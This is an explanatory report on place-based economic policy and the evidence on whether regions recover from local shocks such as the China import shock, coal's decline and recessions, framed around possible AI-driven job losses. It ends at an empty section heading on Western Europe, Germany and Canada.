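# Can Place-Based Policy Cushion the Regions Hardest Hit by AI Automation?

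## What are place-based policies, and what problem are they meant to solve?

Place-based policy is public aid given because of where people or firms are, such as a dam in one valley or a subsidy open only to firms in one region. People-based policy, such as unemployment insurance or retraining, follows people wherever they live. Governments have used both for decades in areas that lost their mines, mills and factories. AI has renewed the question of which to use, though nobody yet knows how many jobs it will remove or how unevenly the losses will be spread across regions. Equitable Growth (2026), a Washington research centre, advises governments to explore place-based options even if AI's job losses prove less geographically concentrated than earlier ones.

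Whether a place needs aid depends on what would happen there without it.

### The textbook recovery

Most people look for work within daily reach of home, so a country has many labour markets rather than one. In the United States, economists usually define these markets as commuting zones, groups of counties within which most residents both live and work. Local markets differ in what they make. In a 2026 chapter for the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, Barreto, Hijzen and colleagues calculated that the average region in the countries they studied would have to move about 20 percent of its workers between industries to match the national mix. In some regions the figure is half or more. So when demand for one industry's product collapses, a few places take most of the damage. Economists use the term local shock for a sudden fall in demand for workers that hits some places much harder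 than others.

Suppose a furniture plant lays off a thousand people. In the textbook account, jobseekers outnumber vacancies, so wages fall, and the cheaper labour attracts firms from elsewhere. Some of the unemployed find work in other local industries, and others move away, leaving fewer people competing for the remaining jobs. Wages and unemployment gradually return to normal without government intervention.

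Blanchard and Katz (1992), in *Regional Evolutions*, tested this account against four decades of data on the US states. After a bad shock, a state's unemployment rate returned to its usual position relative to the nation within about five to seven years, and its wages did so within about ten. Employment did not recover. A shock that cut a state's employment by 1 percent in the first year left it about 1.5 percent lower permanently, relative to the national total. Unemployment fell because workers left. Lower wages attracted some employers, but not enough to make up the loss. They also did little to push people out, because house prices fell too and what a wage could buy locally hardly changed. People seem to have moved mainly because they could not find work.

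Even in the optimistic account, a state "recovers" when enough of its unemployed residents have moved elsewhere. That may suit the national economy, but it is worse for local homeowners and shopkeepers.

### When people stay put

This depends on people being willing and able to move, and many are not. Barreto and colleagues report that in most OECD countries fewer than 3 percent of people move between regions in a year. They also found that after competition from low-wage countries hit European and North American manufacturing in the 2000s, net moves into other industries accounted for less than 15 percent of the fall in manufacturing employment. Net moves to other regions typically accounted for even less, except in Germany. Most of the adjustment came from people leaving employment and, later, from other people entering it.

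People stay where they are because they have parents nearby who look after the children, lack the savings for a deposit, cannot afford housing in the towns that are hiring, or do not hear about the jobs.

If few people leave and few firms arrive, the shock lowers pay and the employment rate (employed people as a share of the working-age population), and both can stay low for a decade or more. The decline can also worsen, because local tax revenue shrinks just as more residents need help, and firms and skilled workers stop investing in a place they expect to decline. The OECD's *The case for place-based policies* (2025) cites Britain's deindustrialisation as a bad case. In the worst-hit places, the employment rate of men fell by around 10 percentage points after the shocks of the 1970s, and by 2011 those places had regained only about a tenth of the loss. Other places cope much better than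 Britain's worst-hit ones.

### Aid to places, aid to people

The debate over how to respond goes back at least to 1966, when the American writer Louis Winnick contrasted "place prosperity" with "people prosperity". He thought politicians used spending on places to buy support, and that the money would do more good if it went directly to the people who needed it.

California's former enterprise zones show how a policy meant to help poor people can still be place-based. *Place-Based Policies* (Neumark and Simpson, 2015) describes how a firm inside a zone could claim a tax credit worth half of a new worker's qualifying wages in the first year, tapering to nothing after five. The credit was place-based because workers qualified mainly by living in a designated low-income neighbourhood, whatever their own circumstances. A well-off resident could qualify by that route, while a poor jobseeker one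 street outside the boundary could not.

Most programmes can be classed as place-based or people-based by whether eligibility depends on location. Some scholars now call the distinction artificial. They rightly point out that the value of a relocation grant, the purest people-based aid, depends on the housing and services in the town the recipient moves to.

Writers also disagree about how much the term should cover. The OECD's *Context and definition* (2025) compares thirteen definitions. Five cover only places that lag or have unused potential, and the other eight cover places of every kind. The OECD's own definition requires support from a higher level of government. Anderson and Westwood (2026), in *The New Political Economy of Place-based Policymaking*, prefer a still narrower definition, a long process in which local people and institutions work out their own plan, as business, city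 government and universities did in Pittsburgh. A standard tax break for poor districts would not qualify under that definition. The broad meaning, aid given because of location, is more useful for weighing evidence, because the programmes economists have evaluated are mostly dams, grants and tax breaks.

These programmes fall into three families.

- Public investment builds things a whole area can use. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal agency, built hydroelectric dams and sold the power locally to encourage manufacturing in a poor region.
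- Incentives to firms pay businesses to invest or hire in a chosen area. Britain's Regional Selective Assistance gave firms grants towards new buildings and machinery in designated "Assisted Areas", with job targets attached.
- Locally delivered help for workers brings services to the town where the jobs went. Australia has run regional adjustment programmes in areas of industrial decline that combine training, peer support, mental health care and help with finding a job.

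The third family is closest to people-based policy. A retraining centre that a government opens because one town lost its car plant is place-based, unlike a retraining voucher that anyone in the country can use, which is people-based.

Programmes often combine these types of policy. The European Union's Structural Funds, worth 278 billion euros between 2007 and 2013, paid for transport links, innovation and training schemes. Gaubert, Hanson and Neumark (2025), in *The Economics of Place-Based Policies*, point out that research offers governments little guidance on how the parts of such packages work together.

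### Measuring how hard a shock could hit

To study local shocks, researchers need a number for how much of each place's work a shock could touch. They call it exposure. The usual recipe takes the change in each industry across the whole country and weights it by that industry's share of local jobs:

exposure of a place = Σ (industry's share of local jobs × industry's national change), summed over all industries

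Suppose an industry shrinks by half nationally while every other industry holds steady. If it employs 20 percent of workers in town A and 2 percent in town B, town A's exposure is 20 × 0.5 = 10 points and town B's is 2 × 0.5 = 1 point.

Exposure shows where jobs could be lost, and researchers then have to find out what happened there. With ten points of exposure, town A could lose more or less than 10 percent of its jobs. Its plant may be efficient enough to survive while others close. If it does close, a new warehouse may hire half the workers, or the cafés that fed them may close too.

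Researchers use the national change rather than the town's own because a local closure can have local causes, such as bad management or years of young people leaving. In the 2013 study that made the method prominent, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimated the effect of the China shock, the surge in Chinese imports from the 1990s on. They used the growth of Chinese imports in countries other than the United States, because America's own imports might reflect problems specific to American industry. The same method can be applied to AI, with occupations and their tasks in place of industries and imports.

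A shift-share calculation does not by itself prove cause and effect. *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2024) describes two ways to defend a causal interpretation. A researcher can argue that the national changes are as good as random, meaning that the industries that shrank were not generally the ones located in places already heading for trouble. This requires many industries, because with only a handful, the biggest losses could fall on troubled towns by chance. Or the researcher can argue that towns with different industry mixes would have followed parallel trends without the shock. If neither argument holds, the researcher may attribute a decline to imports or AI when it would have happened anyway.

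### Why these studies cannot give a national total

Say that after the shock town A's employment rate ends up 4.5 points lower relative to town B's than before. The towns differ by 9 points of exposure, so each point of exposure goes with half a point of lost employment. It is tempting to multiply that by the exposure of the whole country and announce the total number of jobs destroyed. The multiplication does not work, because very different histories produce the same gap. Here are three invented ones, for two towns of equal size, in percentage points of the employment rate:

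| What happened | Town A | Town B | Gap | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only town A suffers | −4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | −2.25 |
| Town B picks up some of A's business | −2.5 | +2 | 4.5 | −0.25 |
| Spending falls everywhere | −7.5 | −3 | 4.5 | −5.25 |

Comparing two towns shows only the difference between them, so it misses anything that affects both equally. Economists call this the missing intercept problem. Solving it requires a model of how regions trade with and draw workers from one another, and the resulting estimates depend on the model's assumptions.

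Evaluations of aid have the same limitation. Neumark and Simpson note that comparing aided areas with unaided ones can show only the relative effect of aid, and that the method assumes aid does not affect the unaided areas.

### What the two sides disagree about

Supporters of place-based policies focus on the residents who stay. If a shock can hold down a town's employment for decades, spending money early may prevent much larger benefit payments and worse health later. A job created where many people are out of work may also do more good than the same job in a boom town, partly because people with jobs tell their neighbours about vacancies.

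Critics argue that aid can keep people in places with no future when they might otherwise have moved to better jobs elsewhere. Gaubert and colleagues add that the money may not reach the people it is meant to help, because a subsidy that makes an area more attractive also raises land prices. In the extreme case where anyone can move freely and no new housing is built, landowners collect the whole benefit.

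Some economists accept both arguments. Benjamin Austin, Edward Glaeser and Lawrence Summers described generous job subsidies in depressed areas as a kind of insurance against local shocks that also distorts people's decisions about where to live.

Much of this debate depends on how many people would move without the aid. If hardly anyone would, aid cannot be trapping them, which weakens the critics' main objection. If many would, aid does harm that does not show up in local job counts. Blanchard and Katz found that American states recovered by losing workers, which supports the critics. Barreto and colleagues found that very little of the later adjustment came from moving, which supports the other side. The two studies cover different decades and very different sizes of place, so neither settles the question for the places and period the other covers.

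Governments already use place-based policies, although it is not settled whether they work. Gaubert and her co-editors observe that enthusiasm for these policies has grown, but that studies supporting particular programmes are still the exception.

### Three tests of success

A new factory with a ribbon across the door proves little. To count as a success, a policy has to pass three tests.

A place-based policy has to help the residents who were hit, and a rising employment rate is not enough to show that it does. After the China shock, total employment in the affected parts of the United States recovered within about a decade, but the people who had been working in local manufacturing when the imports arrived went on earning less. The growing service firms had largely hired young people new to the labour market. A subsidy could also create jobs without helping the workers who were hit, and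 its sponsors could still cite those jobs as evidence of success.

The gains from a place-based policy need to last after the funding ends. Firms may leave when the grants stop, so the useful evidence comes from years after the last payment. That evidence is limited, particularly for small programmes aimed at a few districts.

A place-based policy must also do more than take its gains from elsewhere. When Britain ran enterprise zones in the 1980s, between 50 and 80 percent of the businesses in them had relocated from outside, and the government wound the scheme down. Economists call this spatial shifting. A policy that causes it can still be worthwhile, since the government may want to move work from a town with plenty of it to a town with almost none. But spatial shifting can badly mislead an evaluator who compares a zone with the streets around it. Each job that moves from those streets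 into the zone adds one to the zone's count and subtracts one from theirs, so the gap widens by two jobs when the country has gained none.

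## Do local job losses fade or last?

The case for aiding a town is much stronger if it would otherwise stay poor for decades than if it would recover by itself within a few years.

In the early 1990s many economists thought that American regions recovered quickly after job losses. Researchers using longer records and smaller areas have since found that unemployment usually returns to normal, but the employment rate can stay low for ten years or more. Both can happen because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Russ, Shambaugh and Singh (2022), who traced how this research developed, concluded that local shocks now look far more persistent.

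### States that recovered by losing workers

Blanchard and Katz began with Massachusetts, where unemployment rose from 3.2 percent in 1987 to 9.0 percent in 1991, and asked when it would return to normal. They concluded that states recover as workers leave. They had no direct count of the people who left, so they tracked jobs, unemployment and participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) and assumed that migration explained the rest of any job loss. For every 20 jobs a state lost in a year, 6 more people were unemployed and 1 more had stopped looking, so they attributed the other 13 to migration. After five to seven years, migration accounted for the entire loss.

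The figure of 13 was uncertain even on their own data, because it came from a count of jobs and some people hold two. When they counted employed people instead, only 8 in 20 had left by the end of the first year.

The estimated recovery time is also less certain than it seems. Participation figures for most states began only in 1976, so the model covers 1978 to 1990. Blanchard and Katz fitted it to year-to-year changes and projected the later effects of a shock, rather than tracking states for seven years after each one, so they could easily have missed a small permanent loss. The economist Timothy Bartik had already found that job losses in metropolitan areas left unemployment slightly higher for good. Blanchard and Katz thought this implausible, because states with slow job growth did not generally have higher unemployment.

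Their result also mattered to the debate over a single European currency. Russ and her co-authors recall that economists who asked whether it could work took the United States as their model of a smoothly functioning currency union.

### Counting the people who moved

In the 1990s, the US Census Bureau began estimating moves between states from the addresses on tax returns, which provided better records of migration. *Regional Labor Market Adjustment in the United States* (2017), by Dao, Furceri and Loungani of the International Monetary Fund, used these records to check the older estimate.

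A first test repeated the original method on data from 1976 to 2013 and produced a similar result. Of every ten workers who lost a job, six left the state within a year, two became unemployed and two stopped looking for work.

The method assumes that any sudden change in a state's employment comes from employers, which is often wrong. If a large group of workers reaches retirement age, or many migrants arrive in a border state, employment changes even though employers' demand for workers has not. So Dao and colleagues used the shift-share calculation again, predicting each state's job growth from its mix of industries and how those industries were doing in all the other states. A wave of retirements in Ohio does not affect the prediction for Ohio.

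With this change, none of the ten workers left the state in the first year. Nine were unemployed and one had stopped looking for work. The new estimate matched the tax records, and the old one did not. Over ten years, the same shock led 15 people to leave, compared with 20 under the old method. Both numbers exceed ten because the first job losses cause others. States do still adjust by losing people, as Blanchard and Katz found, but the adjustment takes much longer than they thought.

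Out-migration has also weakened. Using data up to 2013, Dao and colleagues estimated that a bad shock drives out less than a third as many people as it did in the data up to 1990. Booming states still attract people about as strongly as before, or more so. In the first year after a shock, a booming state gains about three times as many people as a state with an equally large bad shock loses, so many of the newcomers must come from places that were doing fine. Dao and colleagues suggest that high rents in the cities with the best jobs keep poorer workers from moving there.

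### When demand keeps falling

The same places stay short of work for decades, even though people move towards jobs over the long run. Among the 50 largest US commuting zones, a ten-point gap in employment rates in 1980 was associated with a gap of about five points in 2010. Over those thirty years, population grew by over 50 percentage points more in the zones with the highest employment rates than in those with the lowest.

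Amior and Manning (2018), in *The Persistence of Local Joblessness*, explain this as a race between jobs and people. Employers leave, residents follow more slowly, and before the residents have caught up more employers leave. They tested the idea on 722 commuting zones with census data going back to 1950, using a model in which population growth depends on two things:

- how fast local employment is growing now
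- how far the employment rate already stood from normal ten years earlier

Over a decade, population changes offset about 40 percent of the initial gap in employment rates. Some jobs return to places where many people are out of work, but jobs also follow people, so a place that loses residents loses some employers too. Combining both responses, Amior and Manning estimate that 68 percent of the gap remains after ten years. If nothing else happens, 46 percent remains after twenty years and 31 percent after thirty.

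The actual gaps shrank by only about half in thirty years, which is too slow for a single shock to explain. Demand has kept falling in the same places, because a region whose industries did badly in one decade tends to have industries that do badly in the next. Amior and Manning also checked whether the gaps exist because people accept scarce work in exchange for a pleasant climate, or because some places have more residents who would be unlikely to work wherever they lived. Adjusting for both made little difference.

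These estimates matter for aid because half the damage from even a one-off closure remains after about eighteen years. If a place's industries are in long decline, a grant that replaces the jobs lost this year does nothing about next year's losses. AI could do similar lasting damage if it gradually took over work in the same places over many years.

### After recessions

A recession is a useful test of whether local job losses last, because national demand eventually returns. If the local damage persists after that, the national slump cannot be what sustains it.

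In *Employment Hysteresis from the Great Recession*, Yagan (2019) used tax records to follow individual Americans from the slump of 2007–09 to 2015. (Hysteresis means an effect that outlasts its cause.) For each extra percentage point that local unemployment rose in the slump, the 2015 employment rate of the people who had lived there was more than 0.3 points lower, even though unemployment rates had recovered by then. Because Yagan followed people rather than places, the result cannot come from employable workers moving out. In an earlier version, Yagan found two explanations that fitted better than a fall in migration: people may lose general skills while out of work, or local demand may never have recovered.

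Yagan also scaled the estimate up to the national level and attributed over half of the age-adjusted fall in the employment rate between 2007 and 2015 to the recession. That step is subject to the missing intercept problem.

In *The Evolution of Local Labor Markets after Recessions*, Hershbein and Stuart (2024) compared areas that lost many jobs with areas that lost few in each US recession from 1973 through 2009, to see whether the Great Recession was unusual. Each time, the areas that lost more went on to have fewer jobs, a lower employment rate and lower earnings per worker. Population also fell, but by less than employment. An earlier version of the study, *Recessions and Local Labor Market Hysteresis*, attributes most of the population decline to fewer people moving in, rather than to residents leaving. Changes in who lived in the area explained less than half of the lasting damage.

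The American Economic Association's summary of the study stresses that lasting local job losses are not new. This contradicts a common view that American regions used to recover but no longer do. Equitable Growth's *Why some parts of the United States will feel the effects* presents that view, noting that the gap in employment rates between states closed within four years of the early-1990s recession but was still open at the end of 2015, more than six years after the Great Recession.

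The difference may come from the size of the areas studied. A state's average can recover while a hard-hit commuting zone within it does not. Most place-based programmes target areas smaller than a state, so Hershbein and Stuart's evidence is more relevant here.

### The China shock after 2010

The most thorough study of a single local shock concerns Chinese imports. The 2013 paper by Autor, Dorn and Hanson followed American commuting zones only to 2007, when the imports were still growing, so its data could not show whether these areas would recover slowly or not at all. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) extended the record to 2019, long after the shock had stopped growing. China supplied 23.4 percent of America's manufactured imports in 2010 and 23.6 percent in 2018.

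They calculated each zone's exposure with the standard shift-share method, using the growth in China's share of the American market for each industry's goods between 2000 and 2012. As in 2013, they used Chinese exports to other rich countries to remove the influence of American conditions. They then compared how more and less exposed zones changed between 2001 and each year from 2002 to 2019. They held constant the share of local jobs in manufacturing, so the comparison is between, for example, a factory town that made furniture and one that made something China did not export.

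For each point of exposure, the share of working-age people with a manufacturing job was 1.45 percentage points lower by 2007, 1.90 lower by 2015 and 1.79 lower by 2019. The loss kept growing for about five years after the imports levelled off, and then hardly shrank.

Multiplying by average exposure gives the main result, a fall of 1.54 percentage points in the manufacturing share, or 55 percent of the actual fall. This is the midpoint of two estimates, 1.59 from a count of jobs and 1.49 from surveys of people. Autor and colleagues then asked how much of this estimated fall became joblessness rather than work in other industries. The fall in total employment was 97 percent as large as the fall in manufacturing on the count of jobs, and 74 percent as large on the surveys. They report the midpoint, 86 percent. On either measure, shops, hospitals and warehouses in the exposed areas took on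 few extra people on balance.

The missing intercept problem also affects the 1.54 estimate, but not comparisons between places. The manufacturing share fell 1.18 points more in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th.

Few people left, and the number of residents fell measurably only among the foreign-born and among native-born adults aged 25 to 39. Income per head was also lower, by about 2.7 percent in 2019 for each point of exposure. That gap had narrowed since 2015, and the 2019 estimate is only borderline statistically significant, so the evidence is weaker for income than for jobs.

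Income per head already includes government payments, which offset little of the loss. These payments rose by about 4 percent for each point of exposure, mostly through Social Security and Medicare, which go mainly to retirees and people whose disabilities keep them from working. Aid for people on low incomes barely changed. In effect, the American system did much more to help people stop working than to help them return to work. The paper also reviews other research on the same places, which found less marriage, more child poverty and more deaths from drugs and alcohol.

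### Bertrand's objections

The journal printed the paper with a critique by the economist Marianne Bertrand, in *Comments and Discussion*. Bertrand doubts that China was a leading cause of the national decline in manufacturing jobs. Manufacturing's share of American jobs fell in a nearly straight line from the mid-1960s to the early 2010s, and the number of factory jobs dropped mostly during two recessions, while Chinese imports grew smoothly. She does not dispute that some communities suffered badly.

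The paper's graphs begin in 2002, so they don't show whether the exposed areas were already falling behind in the 1990s. If they were, part of the gap attributed to imports would have opened anyway. Bertrand also asks whether the shock really ended, since Vietnam and its neighbours may have been selling more to America in the same industries. Their combined share of manufactured imports rose only from 2.6 to 3.8 percent between 2010 and 2018, which is small nationally, but the paper does not test which areas faced that extra competition.

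Bertrand also points out that the areas most exposed to China tended to suffer more in the Great Recession, with a correlation of 0.48 between the two measures of exposure. Earlier research found that a mass layoff costs workers about twice as much over twenty years when unemployment is above 8 percent as when it is below 6 percent. Falling house prices may also have trapped owners who could not sell for enough to repay their mortgage. The recession cannot explain most of the lost factory jobs, because by 2007 exposed areas had already suffered about four fifths of the loss they showed in 2019. But it could still be a large part of why the people who lost those jobs did not find others.

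The remaining gap is exports, which Autor and colleagues left out because the increase in manufactured imports from China was 4.1 times the increase in exports to it. Bertrand replies that "a quarter of a massive number is still a massive number". Cheaper Chinese parts also helped some American firms to hire. Including these gains could change which places are counted as having lost, and how much they lost, but the furniture jobs would still be gone.

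### Coal, Japan and Brazil

To see whether the China shock was unique, Autor and colleagues ran similar comparisons for coal. American mines employed 263,600 people in 1979 and 80,400 in 2000. Commuting zones that depended more on coal had lower employment rates as late as 2006, twenty-six years after the decline began. The employment estimates after that remain negative up to 2019 but are too imprecise to rely on. Pay per worker in these zones was still clearly lower in 2019. Their population hardly responded for the first two decades and fell measurably only in the last few years of the data.

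Coal's decline had a tiny effect on the average commuting zone, a few hundredths of a point on the employment rate, because only 258 of the 722 zones had any coal jobs in 1980. The same calculation for the China shock gives about 1.55 points. But coal suggests that lasting local damage is not new, which supports Hershbein and Stuart. The industry began to shrink in 1980, a decade before the weakening of migration that Dao and colleagues describe, and the damage lasted anyway.

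Some shocks fade, and others never show up in local employment. Japan's exports of cars and other durable goods surged between 1975 and 1985, but researchers have found no effect on employment rates in the exposed American commuting zones. Those places had higher incomes and more graduates than the ones later exposed to China's exports.

In Brazil, local job losses grew over time after the country opened its economy to imports in the 1990s. Rafael Dix-Carneiro and Brian Kovak (2017), as summarised by Autor and colleagues, found that manufacturing in the exposed regions kept shrinking well after the reform, and that employment fell by more than in American areas exposed to Chinese imports. Textbook theory predicts that losses fade as people and firms adjust. A likely reason they grew instead is that agglomeration spillovers, the productivity that firms and workers gain from being near many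 others, work in reverse. When some factories close, their suppliers lose customers and skilled workers leave, and the remaining factories become less productive.

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as recovery. Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, of whom 7,000 work. If it loses 1,000 jobs and 1,430 adults move away over the following years, it has 6,000 workers among 8,570 adults. Its employment rate is back at 70 percent, even though one job in seven is permanently gone. Blanchard and Katz reported both results, but readers mostly remembered the recovery. Job counts can also recover when the workers who were there before the shock do not, as later happened in areas exposed to Chinese import competition.

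The size of the area studied matters because people who leave a mill town often do not go far. If they settle in the state capital, the state's population stays the same even though the town has shrunk, and the state's employment rate may hardly change. In a test on the 54 largest metropolitan areas, Dao and colleagues found that people moved about twice as readily as they did between states. Studies of states therefore tend to miss both the damage to a single town and some of the moves that relieve it.

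The shocks also differ. According to Autor and colleagues, areas hit harder by the Great Recession had recovered about half of their relative loss in the employment rate by 2019 and were attracting new residents by then. Many had housing booms before the crash, so part of what looks like lasting damage may be the end of unsustainable growth. Areas hit by the coal and China shocks had no comparable recovery. Those shocks removed the industry a place depended on, whereas a temporary slump leaves the factories standing, so production can resume when demand returns.

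A region's employment rate can stay low even when many people leave, if the number of jobs has fallen by a larger proportion. In Amior and Manning's data, people moved in large numbers, but gaps in local employment rates persisted because jobs moved too.

The table sets the evidence side by side.

| Shock | Study | Years followed | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses in US states | Blanchard and Katz | Data for 1978–90, projected 12 years ahead | Fewer jobs, but normal unemployment and participation after 5–7 years |
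| Job losses in US states | Dao and colleagues | Data for 1976–2013, projected 12 years ahead | Fewer jobs and residents, with a slower exit of workers than earlier estimates implied |
| Repeated falls in demand, US commuting zones | Amior and Manning | 1950–2010 | 68 percent of a gap in employment rates after ten years |
| US recessions, 1973–2009 | Hershbein and Stuart | Several years after each recession | Fewer jobs, lower employment rates and lower earnings |
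| Great Recession | Yagan | 2007–15 | Employment rate over 0.3 points lower per extra point of local unemployment in 2007–09 |
| Great Recession | Autor and colleagues | 2006–19 | About half of the 2009 gap in employment rates |
| Chinese imports | Autor and colleagues | 2000–19 | Nearly all of the loss in manufacturing jobs, with lower employment rates and income per head |
| Decline of US coal | Autor and colleagues | 1980–2019 | Lower pay up to 2019, and lower employment rates until at least 2006 |
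| Brazil's opening to imports | Dix-Carneiro and Kovak | From the 1990s reform to well after it | Manufacturing losses that were still growing |

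## Which workers and which places recover?

Counting a town's jobs does not show who holds them. If a town loses 1,000 factory jobs and gains 1,000 in clinics and schools, its machinists may have retrained as nurses, or they may be at home while younger people and newcomers do the nursing. The 2021 study of the China shock by Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared places, so it could not separate these two cases. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) tracks individual workers through the same shock, using records from 2000 to 2019, and finds that factory workers mostly did not move into the new jobs in fields such as health care and education.

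### Following workers as well as places

American employers report their workers' pay to state unemployment insurance offices every quarter. The Census Bureau links these reports into a database of each worker's employer, industry and location. Autor and colleagues matched this database to census forms, tax returns and Social Security records to learn each person's age, sex, race and country of birth and, for some people, their education. Their sample covers employees aged 18 to 64 in 43 states.

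With these records they could split the change in a commuting zone's manufacturing jobs since 2000 into four flows, each of them the people who came in minus the people who went out:

- In and out of work: adults who had no recorded job in 2000 and later worked in a local factory, minus factory workers who later had no recorded job.
- Between sectors: people who switched from other local work to a factory, minus those who switched the other way.
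- Between places: people who left a job in another zone for a local factory, minus factory workers who took a job in another zone.
- Ageing: people who were under 18 in 2000 and later worked in a local factory, minus factory workers who had passed 64.

The four flows add up exactly to the change in jobs. The same sum works for jobs outside manufacturing.

Two of the sorting rules affect how to read the results. "No recorded job" covers people living abroad and the self-employed as well as the jobless, so an engineer who emigrates from India in 2008 counts as moving into work, not as moving between places. Anyone over 64 counts under ageing, regardless of their work history. A machinist laid off at 50 in 2003 who never worked again counts as out of work in 2010 but under ageing in 2019. The long-run joblessness figures therefore leave out many of the people who would have had the hardest time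 getting work again.

Autor and colleagues base exposure on the growth in Chinese imports between 2000 and 2007, and report results for each standard deviation of exposure. A zone one standard deviation above average is somewhere around the 80th to 90th percentile, and "highly exposed" below means a zone at that level. As in the 2021 study, they compare zones with the same share of jobs in manufacturing, and the results are differences between places, not national totals.

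### More jobs and a lower employment rate

The table shows the gap between a highly exposed zone and an average one. For jobs, one point is one job per hundred working-age residents the zone had in 2000. The employment rate uses the zone's working-age residents in the year measured.

| Gap, in percentage points | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
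| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate | −1.4 | −1.0 |

The manufacturing loss was about one factory job in seven, and it was still growing twelve years after the imports levelled off. Jobs outside manufacturing made up for only about 60 percent of the loss in the first decade. These jobs then grew fast, mostly after 2014, and by 2019 the highly exposed zones had gained more jobs than the average zone. Their employment rate was still about a percentage point lower, but the gap was no longer statistically significant.

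Jobs can rise while the employment rate falls if the population grows faster than the number of jobs. Suppose an average zone has 100,000 working-age residents, 70,000 of them in work, and neither number changes. A highly exposed zone that started out identical would have 72,100 people in work by 2019 and an employment rate of 69 percent, which implies about 104,500 working-age residents. The new jobs alone would have raised the employment rate by 2.1 points, but population growth lowered it by 3.1 points.

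Population counts are roughly consistent with this, since the working-age population of highly exposed zones grew by about 5 percent relative to the average. But this growth is the least certain part of the result. The estimate drops to 3 percent when Autor and colleagues account for the zones' earlier population patterns. In the example, growth of 3 percent and an employment rate of 69 percent would mean about 1,100 extra jobs, roughly half as many. The 2021 study found no population growth in exposed places. The jobs rebound looks real, but it could easily be smaller than 2.1 points.

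### Where the new workers came from

The flows show how a highly exposed zone ended up with those 2.1 extra points of jobs by 2019:

| Flow | Effect on all jobs, in points |
|---|---|
| People under 18 in 2000 who took jobs there | +1.68 |
| Adults with no recorded job in 2000 who took jobs there | +1.04 |
| Workers who later had no recorded job | −0.42 |
| Fewer workers arriving from jobs in other zones | −0.58 |
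| Fewer workers leaving for jobs in other zones | +0.29 |
| Moves between manufacturing and other sectors | 0 |

These add up to 2.0, and differences in how many workers aged past 64 account for the rest. Moves between sectors cancel out in the total and were small. Factory workers who switched to other local work account for 0.2 points of the 3.5-point growth in other jobs, or about 6 percent.

Young people and immigrants filled the jobs instead. Many of the adults with no recorded job in 2000 were foreign-born people taking their first American job. Autor and colleagues found that the exposed zones did not have more children in 2000, so a larger local generation reaching working age does not explain the increase in young workers. The number of residents aged 18 to 24 fell for the first five or six years, then recovered and kept rising. That timing suggests that the newcomers were responding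 to something that happened after the shock, but with a ten-year lag it is hard to be sure that they were responding to trade.

Young people who never got factory jobs also account for more than half of the decline in manufacturing employment. They reached working age after 2000 and would have worked in the local factory if it had been hiring. Nearly all of them lacked a college degree. Because they were never laid off, counts of displaced workers don't include them.

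### Who lost most

More than half of the new jobs were in health care and education, and most of the others were in shops, restaurants and hotels. The new jobs generally paid less than the ones that had been lost. Autor and colleagues sorted workers into thirds by what Americans earned in 2000. The bottom third accounted for 62 percent of the net gain in jobs, and the top third for only 6 percent.

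An industry's wage premium is the extra it pays compared with what similar workers earn elsewhere. In 2000, 84 percent of manufacturing workers were in industries with above-average premiums, compared with 39 percent of other workers. All of the net job growth in exposed zones was in industries with below-average premiums.

College graduates took more than 95 percent of the net new jobs, many of them well-paid. Workers without degrees lost a similar number of well-paid jobs and gained badly paid ones after 2015. By 2019 they had about as many jobs as in 2000, relative to the average zone, but more of those jobs were badly paid.

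The net job losses fell on native-born white and Black workers without degrees. Black workers held 9 percent of factory jobs in 2000 and white workers 69 percent, yet the two groups' net losses were nearly the same size. Women held about a third of factory jobs but suffered about half of the factory losses, partly because the textile industry collapsed. Women also took about three quarters of the net new jobs, gaining more jobs than they had lost in factories, but the gains went mainly to women other than those who had lost factory jobs. The adult women who entered work in exposed zones were overwhelmingly immigrants, and the younger women were mostly immigrants or Hispanic.

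Autor and colleagues also tracked everyone who had worked in manufacturing in 2000. By 2010, those from highly exposed zones were almost 1 percentage point less likely to have a job than those from average zones. Most of that gap had closed by 2019. In their summary, they still call the fall in employment permanent, but that description fits some groups better than others. People who began in low-premium industries had recovered only about half of their employment loss. People who began in high-premium industries had recovered all of it, though more of them now worked in lower-paying industries. Some of the apparent recovery may also come from excluding people from the comparison once they pass 64.

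Workers' recovery depended a good deal on their starting pay. Factory workers who had been in the top third of earners did almost as well by 2019 as similar workers elsewhere. Those from the bottom and middle thirds were less likely to have a job and much less likely to have climbed into the top third. Middle-third workers were much less likely to make that climb even if they had kept a manufacturing job in the same zone, a loss that a count of layoffs would miss.

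Firms adapted more easily than their workers. Bloom and co-authors (2024), whose study Autor and colleagues discuss, found that about 40 percent of the trade-induced shift from manufacturing to other jobs between 1997 and 2007 took place within the same firms. A company might close a factory in one zone and expand its service business in another. Autor and colleagues infer that these companies moved few of their factory workers into the new jobs, because exposed workers rarely changed both sector and location. The inference is indirect, since the two studies use different records and cover different years, but it is a reason for caution about aid to firms that is meant to help their workers.

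### Why the factory workers stayed

Fewer people in highly exposed zones than in average ones took jobs in other zones, contrary to the textbook account. The gap opened within two years, lasted about a decade and then narrowed. Of every hundred people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000, 1.6 fewer had a job in another zone by 2019, and 2.5 more had a local job outside manufacturing.

The exposed zones did lose workers through migration overall, because arrivals from jobs in other zones fell by more than departures did. Hershbein and Stuart found a similar pattern after recessions. White workers became less likely both to arrive and to leave, while Black, Hispanic and Asian workers taken together became more likely to do both. The latter pattern fits the textbook account better.

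Workers may stay for familiar reasons such as family ties, a lack of savings and falling house prices. Autor and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that the same imports may have hit the towns where these workers would have looked for jobs, leaving them little to gain by moving. They cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data, but the last is plausible for furniture workers, whose skills are worth most in other furniture towns.

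Autor and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that federal money partly pays for the new services in places that have lost their main source of outside income. Factory workers who stay and grow old there draw Social Security and Medicare, which pay for local health care, and the nurses who come to provide it bring children who need schools. If this is right, benefits that people receive wherever they live have been supporting the economies of the places where those workers stayed.

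### Western Europe, Germany and Canada

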